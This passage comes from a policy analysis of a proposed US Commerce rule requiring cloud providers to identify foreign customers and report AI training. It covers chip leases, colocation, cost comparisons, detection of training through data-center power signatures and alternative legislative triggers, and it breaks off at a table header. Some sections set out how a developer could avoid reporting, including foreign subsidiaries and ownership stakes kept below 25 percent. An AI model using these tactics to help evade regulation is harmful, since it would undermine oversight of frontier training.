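The accounting test is a poor guide to the proposed rule. Under that test, both the first version, which is clearly IaaS, and the last, which clearly is not, are leases. Accountants look at whether a company has made a long commitment to a particular asset, which can be a hall or a server.

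Totals in company accounts are a poor guide to how much IaaS a developer buys. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic rents both chips and buildings, so nobody can tell from the total how much would involve an IaaS provider.

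The tax rules come closer, because their test is whether the customer reaches someone else's hardware over a network. That separates the first two versions of the contract from the last two. The match is inexact because the tax rules also cover network access to finished software, which the proposed rule probably excludes. They also differ from a literal reading of the proposed rule when a user keeps leased servers in its own building. The tax rules do not treat this as a cloud transaction, because the user has the machines and does not need the lessor's network to reach them. A chip lessor could reasonably cite this as evidence of what people ordinarily mean by a cloud service, but Commerce would not have to accept it.

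Accounting and tax law also treat affiliates differently. A group's consolidated accounts cancel out leases between its members, whereas tax law generally recognizes contracts between separate companies in a group. The proposed rule's definition of an entity could support either approach.

### Results for the boundary cases

In the table, high confidence means the answer is clear from the text. Moderate confidence means one reading is clearly better, but Commerce or a court might reject it. Low confidence means either result would be reasonable.

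| Arrangement | Is it IaaS? | Confidence | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip lease in which the user keeps the servers and later returns them | Probably | Low | A court might require the lessor to provide some continuing service |
| Sale and leaseback that works as a loan | Probably not | Moderate | The investor gains control of the chips and expects to get them back |
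| Contractor runs chips that the customer owns | Probably not | Moderate | The contractor supplies servers or storage on which the customer can run its own software |
| Lessor supplies the chips and a separate contractor runs them | Probably, for the lessor | Low | The lessor proves to be a lender, or the contractor supplies hardware too |
| Whole bare-metal cluster for one customer for years | Yes | High | The customer takes over possession and maintenance, which lowers the confidence |
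| Joint venture rents its chips to one of its partners | Yes | Moderate | The partner has no contract for the use of the chips |
| Joint venture trains its own model on its own chips | No | High | The venture starts renting chips to a partner or an outsider |
| Subsidiary supplies chips to its parent under a priced contract | Probably | Low | Commerce treats the corporate group as a single entity |
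| Subsidiary supplies chips to its parent without a contract | Probably not | Moderate | The companies' conduct amounts to a formal business relationship |

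## How easily frontier training could fall outside the definition

A foreign developer that buys its own chips and leases data center space for them could train a large model in the United States without dealing with an IaaS provider. How much this matters depends on how much that approach would cost and whether the developer has easier ways to avoid being identified.

### Which customers the rule is about

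Most frontier developers are American, and the proposed rule would largely not affect them. Once a provider has verified that a customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, their account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart", according to the full text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The subpart includes the duty to report AI training. An American laboratory with American owners could therefore rent any number of chips to train its own model, and its provider would not have to report it. The laboratory would have no reporting to avoid by moving to its own chips in leased data center space.

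The laboratory would still have to give its provider some basic details. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have providers collect these from all prospective customers, because a provider cannot know who is foreign until it asks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes this approach because a foreign customer could escape the program by claiming to be American, unless Americans also had to prove their identity.

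Foreign developers often have American subsidiaries, which are harder to classify. Suppose a developer in Seoul forms a Delaware company that rents a cluster in Texas and trains the parent's model there. The Delaware company is a US person because it is organized under US law, so the exemption depends on its beneficial owners. The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A parent company is not an individual, so the provider has to consider the people who own or control the parent.

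If the parent's founder lives in Seoul and owns 40 percent of the parent, the account fairly clearly has a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider must verify the founder's identity even though its customer is American. The text does not explain how to count ownership through another company, but "owns or controls" is broad enough to include the founder's indirect stake.

A parent with thousands of small shareholders is more difficult, because no individual owns 25 percent. Nor does any individual reach 25 percent when a foreign government owns the company. The provider would have to find someone with substantial control, a term that Commerce left undefined and asked the public to comment on. The parent's chief executive in Seoul is the obvious candidate. But if the subsidiary has a president in California with real authority over its budget and staff, the provider might decide that she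 is the only beneficial owner. That would exempt the account, because the definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality.

The duty to report training seems to reach further, because it covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and a subsidiary training its parent's model fits that description well. The proposed rule does not reconcile these words with the exemption. One provision limits the exemption to accounts "opened for use by" the US person, so the provider might have to report if the parent's engineers in Seoul were the real users. The provision quoted above has no such limit. Requiring a report fits the rule's purpose better, but a provider that had checked the Delaware company and its president could reasonably think it had done everything required.

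These questions arise only if the subsidiary rents from an IaaS provider. If the Delaware company instead buys chips and installs them in a leased hall, nobody has to ask who controls the company.

### The avoidance argument

The case that foreign developers could easily avoid the rule this way depends on four premises:

1. A foreign developer can obtain enough chips without renting them.
2. A data-center operator will sell it space and power alone.
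3. Neither the operator nor the supplier of the chips is an IaaS provider.
4. The developer can bear the extra cost and delay.

If all four are true, a foreign developer can train a covered model in the United States without any company having to identify the developer or report the training to Commerce.

The third premise is mostly true, for the reasons given in the sections on colocation, leases and boundary cases. It is weaker for leased chips, because a chip lessor may count as a provider, and for operators that also rent out servers, because § 7.308 is loosely worded. A well-advised developer could avoid both problems by buying its chips outright and choosing a landlord with no cloud business.

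### Buying chips inside the United States

Export controls are the most obvious obstacle to the first premise, but the Export Administration Regulations define an export chiefly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A manufacturer that delivers servers from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia has not exported them, even if the buyer's parent company is foreign. The regulations also treat some disclosures of technology to foreign nationals inside the country as exports, but running software on a chip does not ordinarily reveal how to make the chip.

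*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) similarly described the 2023 controls as mainly governing where hardware is shipped, not where people use its computing power. That description is out of date for data centers abroad, since the November 2026 rule restricts remote access by Chinese and some other foreign companies. But the new rule works through licenses for exported chips. Commerce has no shipment to license when a chip never leaves the United States, so the rule seems to have little bearing on a domestic purchase.

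This leaves most foreign developers free to buy servers. A Korean, French or Emirati company could have an American subsidiary order them and use them where they are delivered. The proposed rule counts all of these companies as foreign, so the avoidance argument applies to more than Chinese companies.

Chinese developers would have more trouble, partly for commercial reasons. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it can receive chips, including through companies that build servers. Nvidia was describing cloud companies, but a supplier would probably be at least as careful with an unfamiliar buyer of 58,000 chips. The US government also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to obtain controlled technology. Few suppliers would want to test whether a domestic sale to a listed company's subsidiary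 is lawful.

The supplier's checks do not fill the gap in the proposed rule, though, because a manufacturer may know who is buying its chips and still have no duty to tell Commerce.

### Finding a landlord

The second premise is easy to support. Selling only space and power is an ordinary business, and some companies with very large clusters rely on it. *Neoclouds*, a measuredai newsletter article about companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, says that CoreWeave leases essentially all of its 49 data centers from other companies. CoreWeave is an IaaS provider, but a developer could sign the same kind of lease.

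But landlords do care who their tenants are. In November 2026, the US government added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix to the Entity List, after an investigation into whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a landlord that had leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, then told its lenders it was ending the contracts. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian business responded by tightening the language of their loan documents.

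These landlords acted without a duty under the proposed rule to identify customers. They depend on banks and investors, who can demand to know about tenants, and DayOne was hoping to sell shares in the United States. A foreign developer under investigation might therefore struggle to find a landlord. A foreign developer with a good reputation would probably be welcome, and the record of its identity would stay in the landlord's files.

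### What 58,000 chips would cost

The fourth premise depends on the numbers. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be five times the interim threshold of 10²⁶ in Order 14110. To finish it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run needs about 58,000 chips. That rate is realistic for Nvidia's B200, whose theoretical peak is more than twice as high at the precision commonly used for training.

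The site needs about 116 megawatts if each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts. That assumption is reasonable because a B200 is rated at about one kilowatt, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

The best available price for the chips comes from a plan to install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, values that cluster at around $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the surrounding racks. At that price, 58,000 chips would cost $4.0 billion. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, drawing on the same report, says the hardware would likely cost more than $2.5 billion, so the $4.0 billion estimate may be somewhat low.

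Leasing a data hall for the chips would be much cheaper. A 116-megawatt hall would cost about $250 million a year at the $181 per kilowatt per month that Digital Realty's larger customers agreed to pay in late 2025. Electricity would add about $80 million a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Rental prices for clusters of this size are mostly private, but OpenAI's spending allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts if growth was steady, and OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a 116-megawatt cluster would cost $1.5 billion a year, or about $420 million for 100 days. The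 estimate would be too low if most of OpenAI's new capacity arrived late in the year, and a smaller customer would probably pay more.

The Abilene joint venture planned to spend $3.4 billion to build 206 megawatts, and the Hyperion partners about $27 billion to build a campus that will initially support two gigawatts. At those rates, $13.5 million to $16.5 million per megawatt, a 116-megawatt site would cost $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion, excluding chips.

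| | Rent a cluster | Put owned chips in a leased hall | Build a data center for owned chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upfront cost | Possibly a deposit, then about $130 million a month | About $4.0 billion | About $5.6 billion to $5.9 billion |
| Cost over three years, before resale | About $4.6 billion | About $5.0 billion | About $5.8 billion to $6.2 billion |
| Time to start | Weeks or months, if a provider has enough chips free | Several months, if a hall with power is ready | One to three years |
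| What the developer can sell afterward | Nothing | The chips | The chips and the building |

The three-year figures for owned chips include electricity but leave out interest, repairs and the staff to run the cluster. Rental prices normally include most of those costs.

The time estimates are rougher than the cost estimates. xAI opened Colossus I within months of leasing the building, but it was unusually fast and the building was an existing, empty factory. Epoch AI notes that even after delivery, companies can take weeks or months to install a cluster and get it running. Constructing a new data center takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that Hyperion's first phase will open in January 2028, at least two years after its partners confirmed their financing. A 116-megawatt site would be much smaller and might open sooner if its owner could get a power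 connection.

The comparison depends heavily on how long the developer needs the chips. For a single 100-day run, owning them is a poor deal. By the end of the run, the developer would have spent about $4.1 billion on chips, rent and electricity, and it would have to sell the chips for about 92 percent of what it paid for them to match the cost of renting. If they sold for 70 percent, the run would cost $1.3 billion, roughly three times the rental price. The developer might also still owe rent on the hall, whose lease would usually have years left.

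Over three years, most of the difference disappears. The developer that owns its chips spends about $400 million more than the renter, but it could recover that amount by selling the chips at the end for a tenth of what it paid. Their resale value is uncertain because new generations of chips arrive quickly. The Valor leases suggest that investors prefer not to rely on resale, since the rent appears to cover the full price of the chips.

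A developer could bear the extra cost if it can raise $4 billion upfront and would keep a cluster busy for years. ByteDance's plans in Malaysia involve hardware worth more than $2 billion, though another company would own it. A small laboratory that needs one large training run could not afford this, so renting would be its only realistic choice.

The extra money would only spare the developer a report, because the proposed rule does not ban foreign training. The provider would have 15 days to report the developer's identity, its ultimate beneficial owner, the run's estimated number of operations, its expected dates, the type of chip and how the developer protects the finished model from theft. Few companies would spend an additional $900 million on a single run to keep those facts from Commerce, unless they expected the report to lead to restrictions. But a developer that preferred to own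 its chips anyway would avoid the report at no extra cost.

### How developers hold their chips now

Most frontier developers still rent their computing hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its hardware before SpaceX acquired it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

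The 116 megawatts in the example above would be about 6 percent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer could fit a covered run into a fraction of one large site, so a rule that covered most frontier capacity could still miss individual runs.

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest as of late 2026 illustrate whether different arrangements would fall within the definition if the users were foreign.

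| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing equipment | Would an IaaS provider have duties if the user were foreign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 megawatts | Only for capacity it rents to others |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 megawatts | Yes, for capacity that Anthropic rents |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 megawatts | Yes, for capacity that OpenAI rents |
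| Prometheus | Meta | 676 megawatts | No, for Meta's own training |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | Only for capacity it rents to others |

The developer is not a simple colocation customer in any of the five. This is some evidence that the definition fits current practice fairly well, because a developer without its own chips usually gets them from a company that is plainly an IaaS provider.

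Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, when it included 86 sites. Smaller and more obscure sites are the most likely to be missing, and those might include leased halls. Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal tests. It works from permits, company disclosures and satellite images, and the images cannot show who bought the chips.

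Developers may also be moving from renting computing power to owning it. Epoch AI mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to invest in their own computing. If American developers start buying chips to save money, foreign developers may do the same, and more training would then fall outside the definition without anyone trying to avoid the definition.

### Documented cases

No foreign developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model on its own chips in an American landlord's building. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this does not happen, because neither the landlord nor the tenant has to announce it.

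The closest American example is Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that the chip company Cerebras built with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction* describes a $100 million contract between them for the first three systems in a planned network of nine. Cerebras put the first in a colocation facility in Santa Clara, California, that belongs to Colovore. G42 is foreign, and Colovore appears to supply only the building and its services.

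But Cerebras operates the machine, unlike an ordinary colocation provider. If Cerebras also owned it and let G42 run its own software, Cerebras would be an IaaS provider with G42 as its customer. If G42 owned it, Cerebras would look more like a contractor running a customer's cluster, which is probably not IaaS. An American company would know about the training in either case, but would have to report it only if it were an IaaS provider.

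Chinese developers often lease data-center space at home. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), a Russian report relaying estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, uses about a fifth of China's data-center capacity and leases most of it from other operators. The proposed rule would not reach that capacity, and much of it presumably runs ByteDance's ordinary services. ByteDance's leasing still shows that a large AI developer can work mainly from buildings it does not own.

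A case in Malaysia is closer to the avoidance argument, but the facts are disputed. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by YTL. Speedmatrix had pledged its computer equipment as collateral for financing from an Alibaba subsidiary. YTL said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity, and called reports that it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

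If the report is correct, Alibaba had something close to its own cluster in another company's building without owning the chips. YTL also said that the November export rule did not affect its colocation services. An American landlord would take a similar position under the proposed rule, arguing that it houses the machines but does not provide access to them.

### Cheaper ways out

A developer could avoid the proposed rule without buying anything, most simply by renting from a foreign company that uses its own chips abroad. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*, Morales (2026) describes how the British company Nscale rented out chips in Norway to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The proposed rule would have required nothing of Nscale, because it is not a US person and its chips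 were not in the United States.

The case also shows how little a corporate name can reveal about who owns a company. The documents Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Nscale may have known who owned Spring, but an investor reading the filing would have had to work it out.

The planned cluster in Malaysia is another foreign rental. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the chips, and ByteDance would use them. According to The Decoder, Aolani told the *Wall Street Journal* that its customers neither own nor have claims over its chips. ByteDance would therefore be an ordinary cloud customer, and the proposed rule would not cover the training only because Aolani is foreign. Nvidia said at the time that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design".

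The November rule has made this route harder for Chinese companies. A B200 scores about 36,000 on the export rules' measure of chip capability, so roughly 330 of them reach the rule's threshold of 12 million. Spring's 2,000 chips total about six times that threshold, so new exports for such a customer would need a license.

Developers from other countries can still rent abroad. In their comment on the proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer identification program but recommended that Commerce postpone the training reports until allied governments had agreed to adopt similar rules. They argued that reporting duties that fell only on American providers could push both well-meaning and malicious developers toward foreign ones. ITIF expected law-abiding customers to leave to avoid the risk.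 Neither comment measures how many would go, and a developer might stay for the better chips or prices that American providers offer, but moving would cost far less than $4 billion.

A developer could also stay with an American cloud company but sign the contract with a foreign subsidiary, which Commerce does not count as a US provider. If an Irish subsidiary owned the chips and rented them out from Dublin, the customer might get the same machines, support and price as before, and the subsidiary would have no duties.

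This works less well if the subsidiary gets the chips through an account with its American parent, because the subsidiary would then look like a foreign reseller. The provider would have to arrange its business carefully to keep this option available, while the customer would only have to sign with a different affiliate.

The remaining option is to hide the real owner. ITIF expected bad actors to use shell companies, false identities, stolen payment details and verified accounts bought from other people, but it was mainly thinking of hackers, who need only a few servers for a short time. A developer renting 58,000 chips would negotiate for months with a provider that had strong reasons to check whether the developer could pay, so a crude false identity would probably fail.

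A less visible method is to keep each foreign investor's stake below the 25 percent threshold. Five investors could each own 20 percent of a Delaware company and appoint an American president. None would be a beneficial owner through ownership, so the provider would have to discover that one of them was really in control. The rule calls for "reasonable due diligence", which a provider could exercise and still miss a well-hidden arrangement. Concealment also carries more legal risk than the other methods. False statements to Commerce are prohibited even when made through another person, which could cover a customer that lied to its provider about facts the provider then reported.

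Compared with these options, buying chips and leasing a hall is an expensive way to avoid the rule. It makes most sense for a developer that wants to train inside the United States, perhaps because its staff are there or because it cannot get enough power elsewhere. It may also appeal to a company that does not trust any cloud provider with its model. The November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of exported chips but does not seem to restrict their use of chips that stay in the United States, which could give them a reason to train there. Suppliers' caution and other American laws, including those on foreign investment, would still make that risky.

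### The words against evasion

The proposed rule's language against evasion would not stop any of this. The definition of "transaction" includes any arrangement "designed or intended to evade or circumvent the application of § 7.307", the section on special measures. It does not mention § 7.302, on customer identification, or § 7.308, on training reports.

The wording may achieve little even for special measures. Section 7.307 lets Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts, and it does not use the word "transaction". If Commerce barred a Korean developer from opening accounts with American providers, the developer could still lease a data hall from a landlord, because the lease would not be an IaaS account even if it were called a transaction.

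The wording could matter under § 7.308, which does use the term. An IaaS provider that knew of an arrangement to evade a special measure might have to report it if the arrangement could result in covered training. But the additional words would rarely change the outcome for a lease, which is already a transaction because the tenant pays for a service, but has no party that must file the report.

The enforcement section is broader. It prohibits conspiring to break the regulations or helping others break them, but these prohibitions apply only if someone has violated the rule or an order made under it. A landlord that is not an IaaS provider violates neither by failing to identify its tenant, and the tenant has no duty to identify itself to Commerce. This would probably be true even if the tenant's emails showed that it chose the lease to avoid a report.

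## Definitions that would include data-center operators

Commerce could close the gap by rewriting the definition to cover landlords and colocation operators. The benefit would depend on what those companies know, and an operator usually knows far more about who its tenants are than about the work they do there.

### What an operator could tell Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security would require every provider to collect a customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, and means and source of payment. Providers would also record the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers its account, and keep their records for two years after the account closes. A report on AI training would also include facts about the training run.

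| Information in the proposed rule | Would a landlord or colocation operator have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Name, address and contacts | Yes, in the contract and the list of people allowed to enter |
| Means and source of payment | Yes, including any parent company that guarantees the rent |
| Beneficial owners | Partly, from credit checks and lenders' questions |
| Internet addresses used for access | Usually not, unless the operator also sells the internet connection |
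| Existence and dates of a training run | Only by inference from power use, deliveries and what the tenant has said |
| Number of operations | A rough upper limit, from power use over time |
| Type of chip | Sometimes, from delivery records or the cooling design |
| Protection of the finished model from theft | Only the building's physical security |

Identifying the customer is the easy part, because landlords and their lenders already check who will pay the rent. The bureau asks only for a "reasonable belief" about who the customer and its owners are, and months of negotiation should provide that. A credit check might not reveal every individual with a 25 percent stake, but the landlord could ask before signing, when the tenant has the most reason to answer.

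Landlords would have trouble collecting the internet addresses their tenants log in from. A tenant's engineers usually reach their machines over a carrier's line, and the landlord never sees those addresses. If Commerce declared leases to be IaaS without changing the data requirements, landlords would have to ask tenants for the addresses and could not check the answers. Any definition that includes landlords therefore needs a shorter list of required data.

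A landlord's report would be useful even if it only identified the tenant. Commerce would know which foreign companies had leased large amounts of power for computing in the United States, and could question them directly. Commerce could also apply special measures to leases, which it cannot do if a lease is not an IaaS account. Those measures would be more severe for a tenant than for a cloud customer, who can look for another provider, because a developer that lost its building would have to move tens of thousands of chips to a site with enough power.

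Covering data-center operators might also have some value abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and argued that American operators give the government a way to regulate chips already in other countries. The proposed rule would provide little of this benefit, because Commerce excludes foreign subsidiaries, and American operators may well own their foreign data centers through them.

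### From cloud records to electricity bills

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early account of what computing providers can observe, draws on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. It found that providers already have customers' details and billing records of how much hardware each customer uses and for how long. Providers also track power use and traffic between machines, and some track how busy each chip is. They normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

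Heim and colleagues concluded that, for companies that make computing available to others, this is probably enough to recognize large-scale training and estimate how many operations it used. Of this information, a landlord has only the customer's details and the power readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cloud providers' records as a highly feasible basis for monitoring, but notes that they do not cover computers on a company's own premises. A developer's own chips in a leased hall are missing from cloud records for the same reason.

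One of the methods that Heim and colleagues describe works for landlords, though crudely. It treats the total computing a customer uses as an upper limit on the size of any single job. Suppose a tenant draws 30 megawatts for 120 days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it has about 15,000 chips, and at 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, they could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The landlord can therefore tell that the site was large enough for a training run above the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not whether one took place, because the tenant might have spent those months answering users' questions with a finished model.

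### Recognizing training by its rhythm

A better meter might distinguish training a model from serving a finished one. In each step of a large training run, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second across the whole cluster. Chips that serve a finished model handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use usually has no such regular cycle.

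In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside a data center's computers could detect the power cycle of AI training. They simulated five-minute recordings from data centers that were supposed to be serving models, and in some recordings they replaced that work with training. Their detector tracks the cycle as it drifts. When the tenant didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of the training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the other recordings.

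The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Billing meters commonly record consumption over intervals of 15 minutes or more, so a landlord could not use its existing records for detection and would need a new meter for each large tenant.

The result is promising but a weak basis for a legal duty. All the power data was synthetic, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked their model of ordinary use against measurements from real sites. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use, so work other than training, such as running a finished model over a large batch of files, could also set it off. It also does not measure the size of a run, so a tenant it flags may be training many small models that nobody has to report.

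A 1 percent false-alarm rate would also mean about three false alarms a day at every innocent site, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms with a second test that combines a whole day's readings. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes training from other work with 97 percent accuracy by measuring the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. The probe goes on the chip's own supply cables, inside a tenant's server that the landlord has no right to open.

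Colocation operators may have better data than landlords of whole buildings. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) uses each customer's past power, temperature and humidity readings to predict when an operator will break its service promises. Operators can evidently keep records for each customer, though the paper doesn't use them to detect AI training. It says large models are mostly trained in hyperscale data centers and attributes colocation's AI growth to the use of finished models. Searching colocation cages for training would therefore mean checking many customers who do none.

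A landlord covered by the proposed rule could have to report even without a special meter, because Commerce can infer "knowledge" from willful avoidance of the facts. A company that designed liquid cooling for 50,000 chips and leased the building to an AI developer would struggle to claim that it suspected nothing. Commerce also asked which "Red Flags" should create a presumption that a foreign person is training a covered model, and a lease of that size might be one. But if the presumption were based on size, the resulting reports would describe capacity and omit most details of the training run.

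### Five other triggers

Other laws and proposals cover buildings, clusters and access to chips without broadening a definition of cloud computing. They include the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, California's SB 1047, a second Commerce proposal from September 2024, and the Remote Access Security Act in Congress.

| Law or proposal | What brings a company in | Threshold | Main duty | Status |
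| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 | Providing a data-center service | Generally a medium-sized company or larger | Manage cyber risks and report incidents | In force, through national laws |
| UK bill | Operating a data center | 1 megawatt, or 10 if the owner alone uses it | Manage risks, report incidents and register | Still a bill on 30 June 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Operating a cluster that a customer uses | 10²⁰ operations per second, and enough use to train a covered model | Identify the customer and assess its plans | Vetoed in September 2024 |
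| Commerce's September 2024 proposal | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Report to Commerce every quarter | No final rule |
| Remote Access Security Act | A foreign person's remote access to a controlled item | Left largely to Commerce's licensing rules | Obtain a license | Passed the House; in a Senate committee in August 2026 |

A drafter can easily name data-center landlords, as NIS2 does. It defines a cloud computing service much as NIST does, with features such as on-demand use and a shared, elastic pool of resources, and it defines a data-center service separately. The latter provides structures for housing, connecting and operating computing equipment, together with power distribution and environmental control. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text) add that a data center is not always part of a cloud, and that "data-center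 service" does not cover a company's in-house data center.

That is fairly good evidence that regulators ordinarily treat "cloud" and "data center" as different businesses. It is weaker evidence of what Order 13984 means, since the EU adopted NIS2 almost two years after the order. NIS2 also has a different purpose. It requires operators to protect their own systems and give regulators their own details, but not to identify their tenants.

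The UK bill makes the same kind of distinction and adds size thresholds. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, describes a data-center service as providing a structure with a hall for IT equipment and supporting systems for electricity, environmental control, security and resilience. Size is measured by "rated IT load", the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The bill covers a data center of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if the owner runs it solely for its own needs.

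That definition would clearly include most colocation operators and wholesale landlords. It might not include the landlord of a powered shell, because the tenant installs the cooling. It would cover a campus that a developer owns and uses alone, as long as the campus reached 10 megawatts. The proposed rule would not cover such a campus, because it applies only where there is a customer.

Like NIS2, the bill would require operators to report details about themselves but not about their tenants. An operator would have three months from its designation to give the regulator, Ofcom, its name, address, contact details and representatives. But Ofcom could also demand information, interview staff and enter buildings, and ministers could add to the required information through secondary legislation. The British government could use these powers as a starting point for finding out about large tenants.

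The bill had not become law when the UK government last updated its *Summary of the Bill* on 30 June 2026. The law firm Gowling WLG expected it to receive Royal Assent later in the year and to take effect through further regulations. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, expected it to be fully in effect by 2028.

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, defined a computing cluster as machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, anyone who operated such a cluster would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep the ability to shut down the customer's work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September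 2024, and California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its duties on developers.

The word "operates" in SB 1047 would probably have excluded landlords, because running a building's chillers is not operating a cluster. A tenant that runs its own chips is an operator but has no customer, so the duty to identify customers would not have applied. SB 1047 would therefore have left the main gap open. The proposed rule probably excludes a contractor that runs a customer's cluster. SB 1047 would have clarified that contractor's position, because the contractor plainly operates the machines and the customer plainly uses them.

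Eight months after the IaaS proposal, Commerce proposed a different basis for reporting. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* would have required quarterly reports from American persons that acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster, or planned to within six months. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. American persons that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations would also have had to report. The test did not depend on having a customer, so a developer could not have avoided it by buying its chips or its building.

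The September proposal depended on the now-revoked Order 14110 and on the Defense Production Act, which covers the industrial capacity needed for national defense. Commerce never issued a final rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require export-control licenses for remote access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026). Remote access includes a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item subject to US jurisdiction, according to the congressional summary reproduced in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would not require every provider to identify its customers.

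Its trigger could include a case that the IaaS definition excludes. If a developer in Seoul owned chips in Virginia through a Delaware subsidiary, its engineers would still be foreign persons reaching the chips over a network. The trigger, as the summary describes it, doesn't depend on who owns the chips or whether anyone sells a service. The landlord would still have a good argument that it gives no access, since it doesn't supply the login or, usually, the connection. The subsidiary would probably be the license applicant.

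The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August. Commerce has since restricted some remote access through the November export rule, which may make the bill less urgent.

### Four ways to rewrite the rule

Commerce or Congress could adapt these triggers to the proposed rule's purpose. Four possible versions are:

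1. **Name colocation.** IaaS also includes space, power and cooling for a customer's own computers in a shared data center.
2. **Cover access to hardware.** An IaaS provider is anyone who gives a customer access to computing hardware, whoever owns it.
3. **Use a megawatt threshold.** An operator must identify any customer to which it provides a building, or space in one, with at least 20 megawatts for computing equipment.
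4. **Cover possession of a cluster.** Anyone who possesses a cluster in the United States above a set capacity must report it, along with any covered training on it.

The table names the company that would have duties under each version if the developer were foreign and the site large enough.

| Arrangement | Proposed rule | Name colocation | Access to hardware | Megawatt threshold | Possession of a cluster |
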